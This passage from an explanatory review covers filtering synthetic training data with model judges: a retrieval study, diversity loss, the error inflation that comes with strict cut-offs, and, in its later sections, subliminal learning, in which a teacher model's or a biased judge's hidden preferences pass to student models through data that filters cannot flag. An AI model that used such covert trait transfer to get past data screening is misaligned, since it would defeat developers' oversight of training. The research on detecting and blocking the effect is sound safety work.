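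Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, found a similar mismatch, with stronger evidence that quality had improved. Their pipeline turned Korean conference talks into questions and answers, with two optional steps. One rewrote the transcript first, and the other used a judge to filter the finished pairs and rewrote those that failed. Four model judges and six human experts all preferred the version with both steps, by 0.18 and 0.22 points respectively on a five-point scale.

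Six models then answered questions about the talks, using the pairs as reference material. Their accuracy was 0.767 with neither filtering nor transcript rewriting, and 0.748 with both. Filtering alone raised it to 0.785, but that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rewriting the transcript alone lowered it to 0.706. The filter left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged and could not add facts, so it mostly improved the wording. Since the models only read the pairs, the study can't show what effect training on them would have had.

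### Lost variety

A filter can make a dataset narrower even if every text it keeps is good. Suppose half of the generated questions are hard, and the panel passes 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Hard questions then fall from 50% of the dataset to 36%. A developer can detect this by comparing the mix of topics and difficulty levels before and after filtering, then generate more of the kinds of text that have become less common.

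*FaithLens* (2025), a project to detect unsupported claims, filters its data for correct labels and good explanations, then groups similar examples and uses the groups to keep the dataset varied. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trained models to reason about images and text, filtering by difficulty and length lowered performance, though neither filter used a panel of judges. Its developers attributed the drop to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

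*SPARQ* (2025) compared selecting maths training problems for quality with selecting them for diversity, keeping the number of problems equal. Selecting for quality helped on test problems similar to the training data, and selecting for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones. Selecting for both gave the best results at almost every dataset size.

More variety isn't always better. Guha and colleagues got an average score of 41.3 with two good sources of code questions, but only 36.4 with 16 sources of mixed quality. In the African-language study, the classifier trained on the most diverse selection performed worst, while ranking by judged quality hardly changed diversity.

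### Selecting harder on the same score

A judge's score reflects both the quality of the text and the judge's error:

score = quality + error.

A text can therefore get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a high cut-off favours both kinds. The table shows how far the kept texts are above the pool average, in standard deviations of quality, if quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance.

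| Share of texts kept | Score | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

A stricter cut-off still improves quality here, but it also increases how much the judge overrates the kept texts. With one judge, 50% of the apparent improvement is due to judge error. Averaging three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 reduces that share to 37%, and adding more such judges would never reduce it below 28%.

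Stricter filtering can also make the data worse. Suppose a pool has 700 good texts and 150 false ones whose errors the judges can't detect. At a cut-off of 7, the judges pass 80% of each group, so 18% of the kept texts are false. But if the false texts sound more confident, a cut-off of 9 might pass 50% of them and only 30% of the good ones. Then 26% of the kept texts would be false.

There is little direct evidence of such a decline. Kazoom and colleagues also selected examples by how much a small model predicted they would help training. Accuracy rose from 91.94% to 92.60% as the cut-off moved from the 60th to the 80th percentile, then fell to 92.17% at the 90th. The fall is small enough to be due to chance, and the cut-off applied to predicted usefulness, not to a judge's score. *WebSTAR*'s comparison of cut-offs showed no clear decline up to 8 out of 10.

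### Hidden traits in filtered text

Training can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, had it write unrelated material such as lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. A "student" model trained on what remained still became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

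van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models and confirmed the effect. They also tested other preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

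The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model with a preference for an animal from ordinary lists, and it did little better than chance. A panel that reads such lists one at a time would have no visible reason to reject them. A unanimous vote to keep a text therefore shows that the judges found nothing wrong with its content, but a model trained on that text might still learn something they didn't detect.

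*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a student model can pick up another model's preference from filtered text in ordinary language, not only from number lists, which are unusual training data. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased texts while prompted to love an animal, and two judges and several keyword checks screened the results. A student trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference strongly for two of five animals, weakly for two others and not detectably for the fifth. No human confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful, so some visible hints may have remained.

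Subliminal learning varies with the model and the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight further tasks, but when the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. The paper also presents a method for finding and blocking hidden traits, which worked without harming performance on the intended task.

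Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found stricter limits on subliminal learning. LoRA saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Developers who train all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned the models in the original experiments.

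A judge might also pass on a trait through its scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers and rewarded them according to scores from a judge that had been made to favour a particular animal. The small models never saw anything the judge wrote, yet their preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none with judges from a different model family.

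That experiment used scores as training rewards, whereas a filter uses them once to choose texts. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which hidden traits also passed through data selection. Choosing judges from a different family than the model being trained may reduce this risk, although Kim and Choi tested only student models with fewer than two billion parameters.
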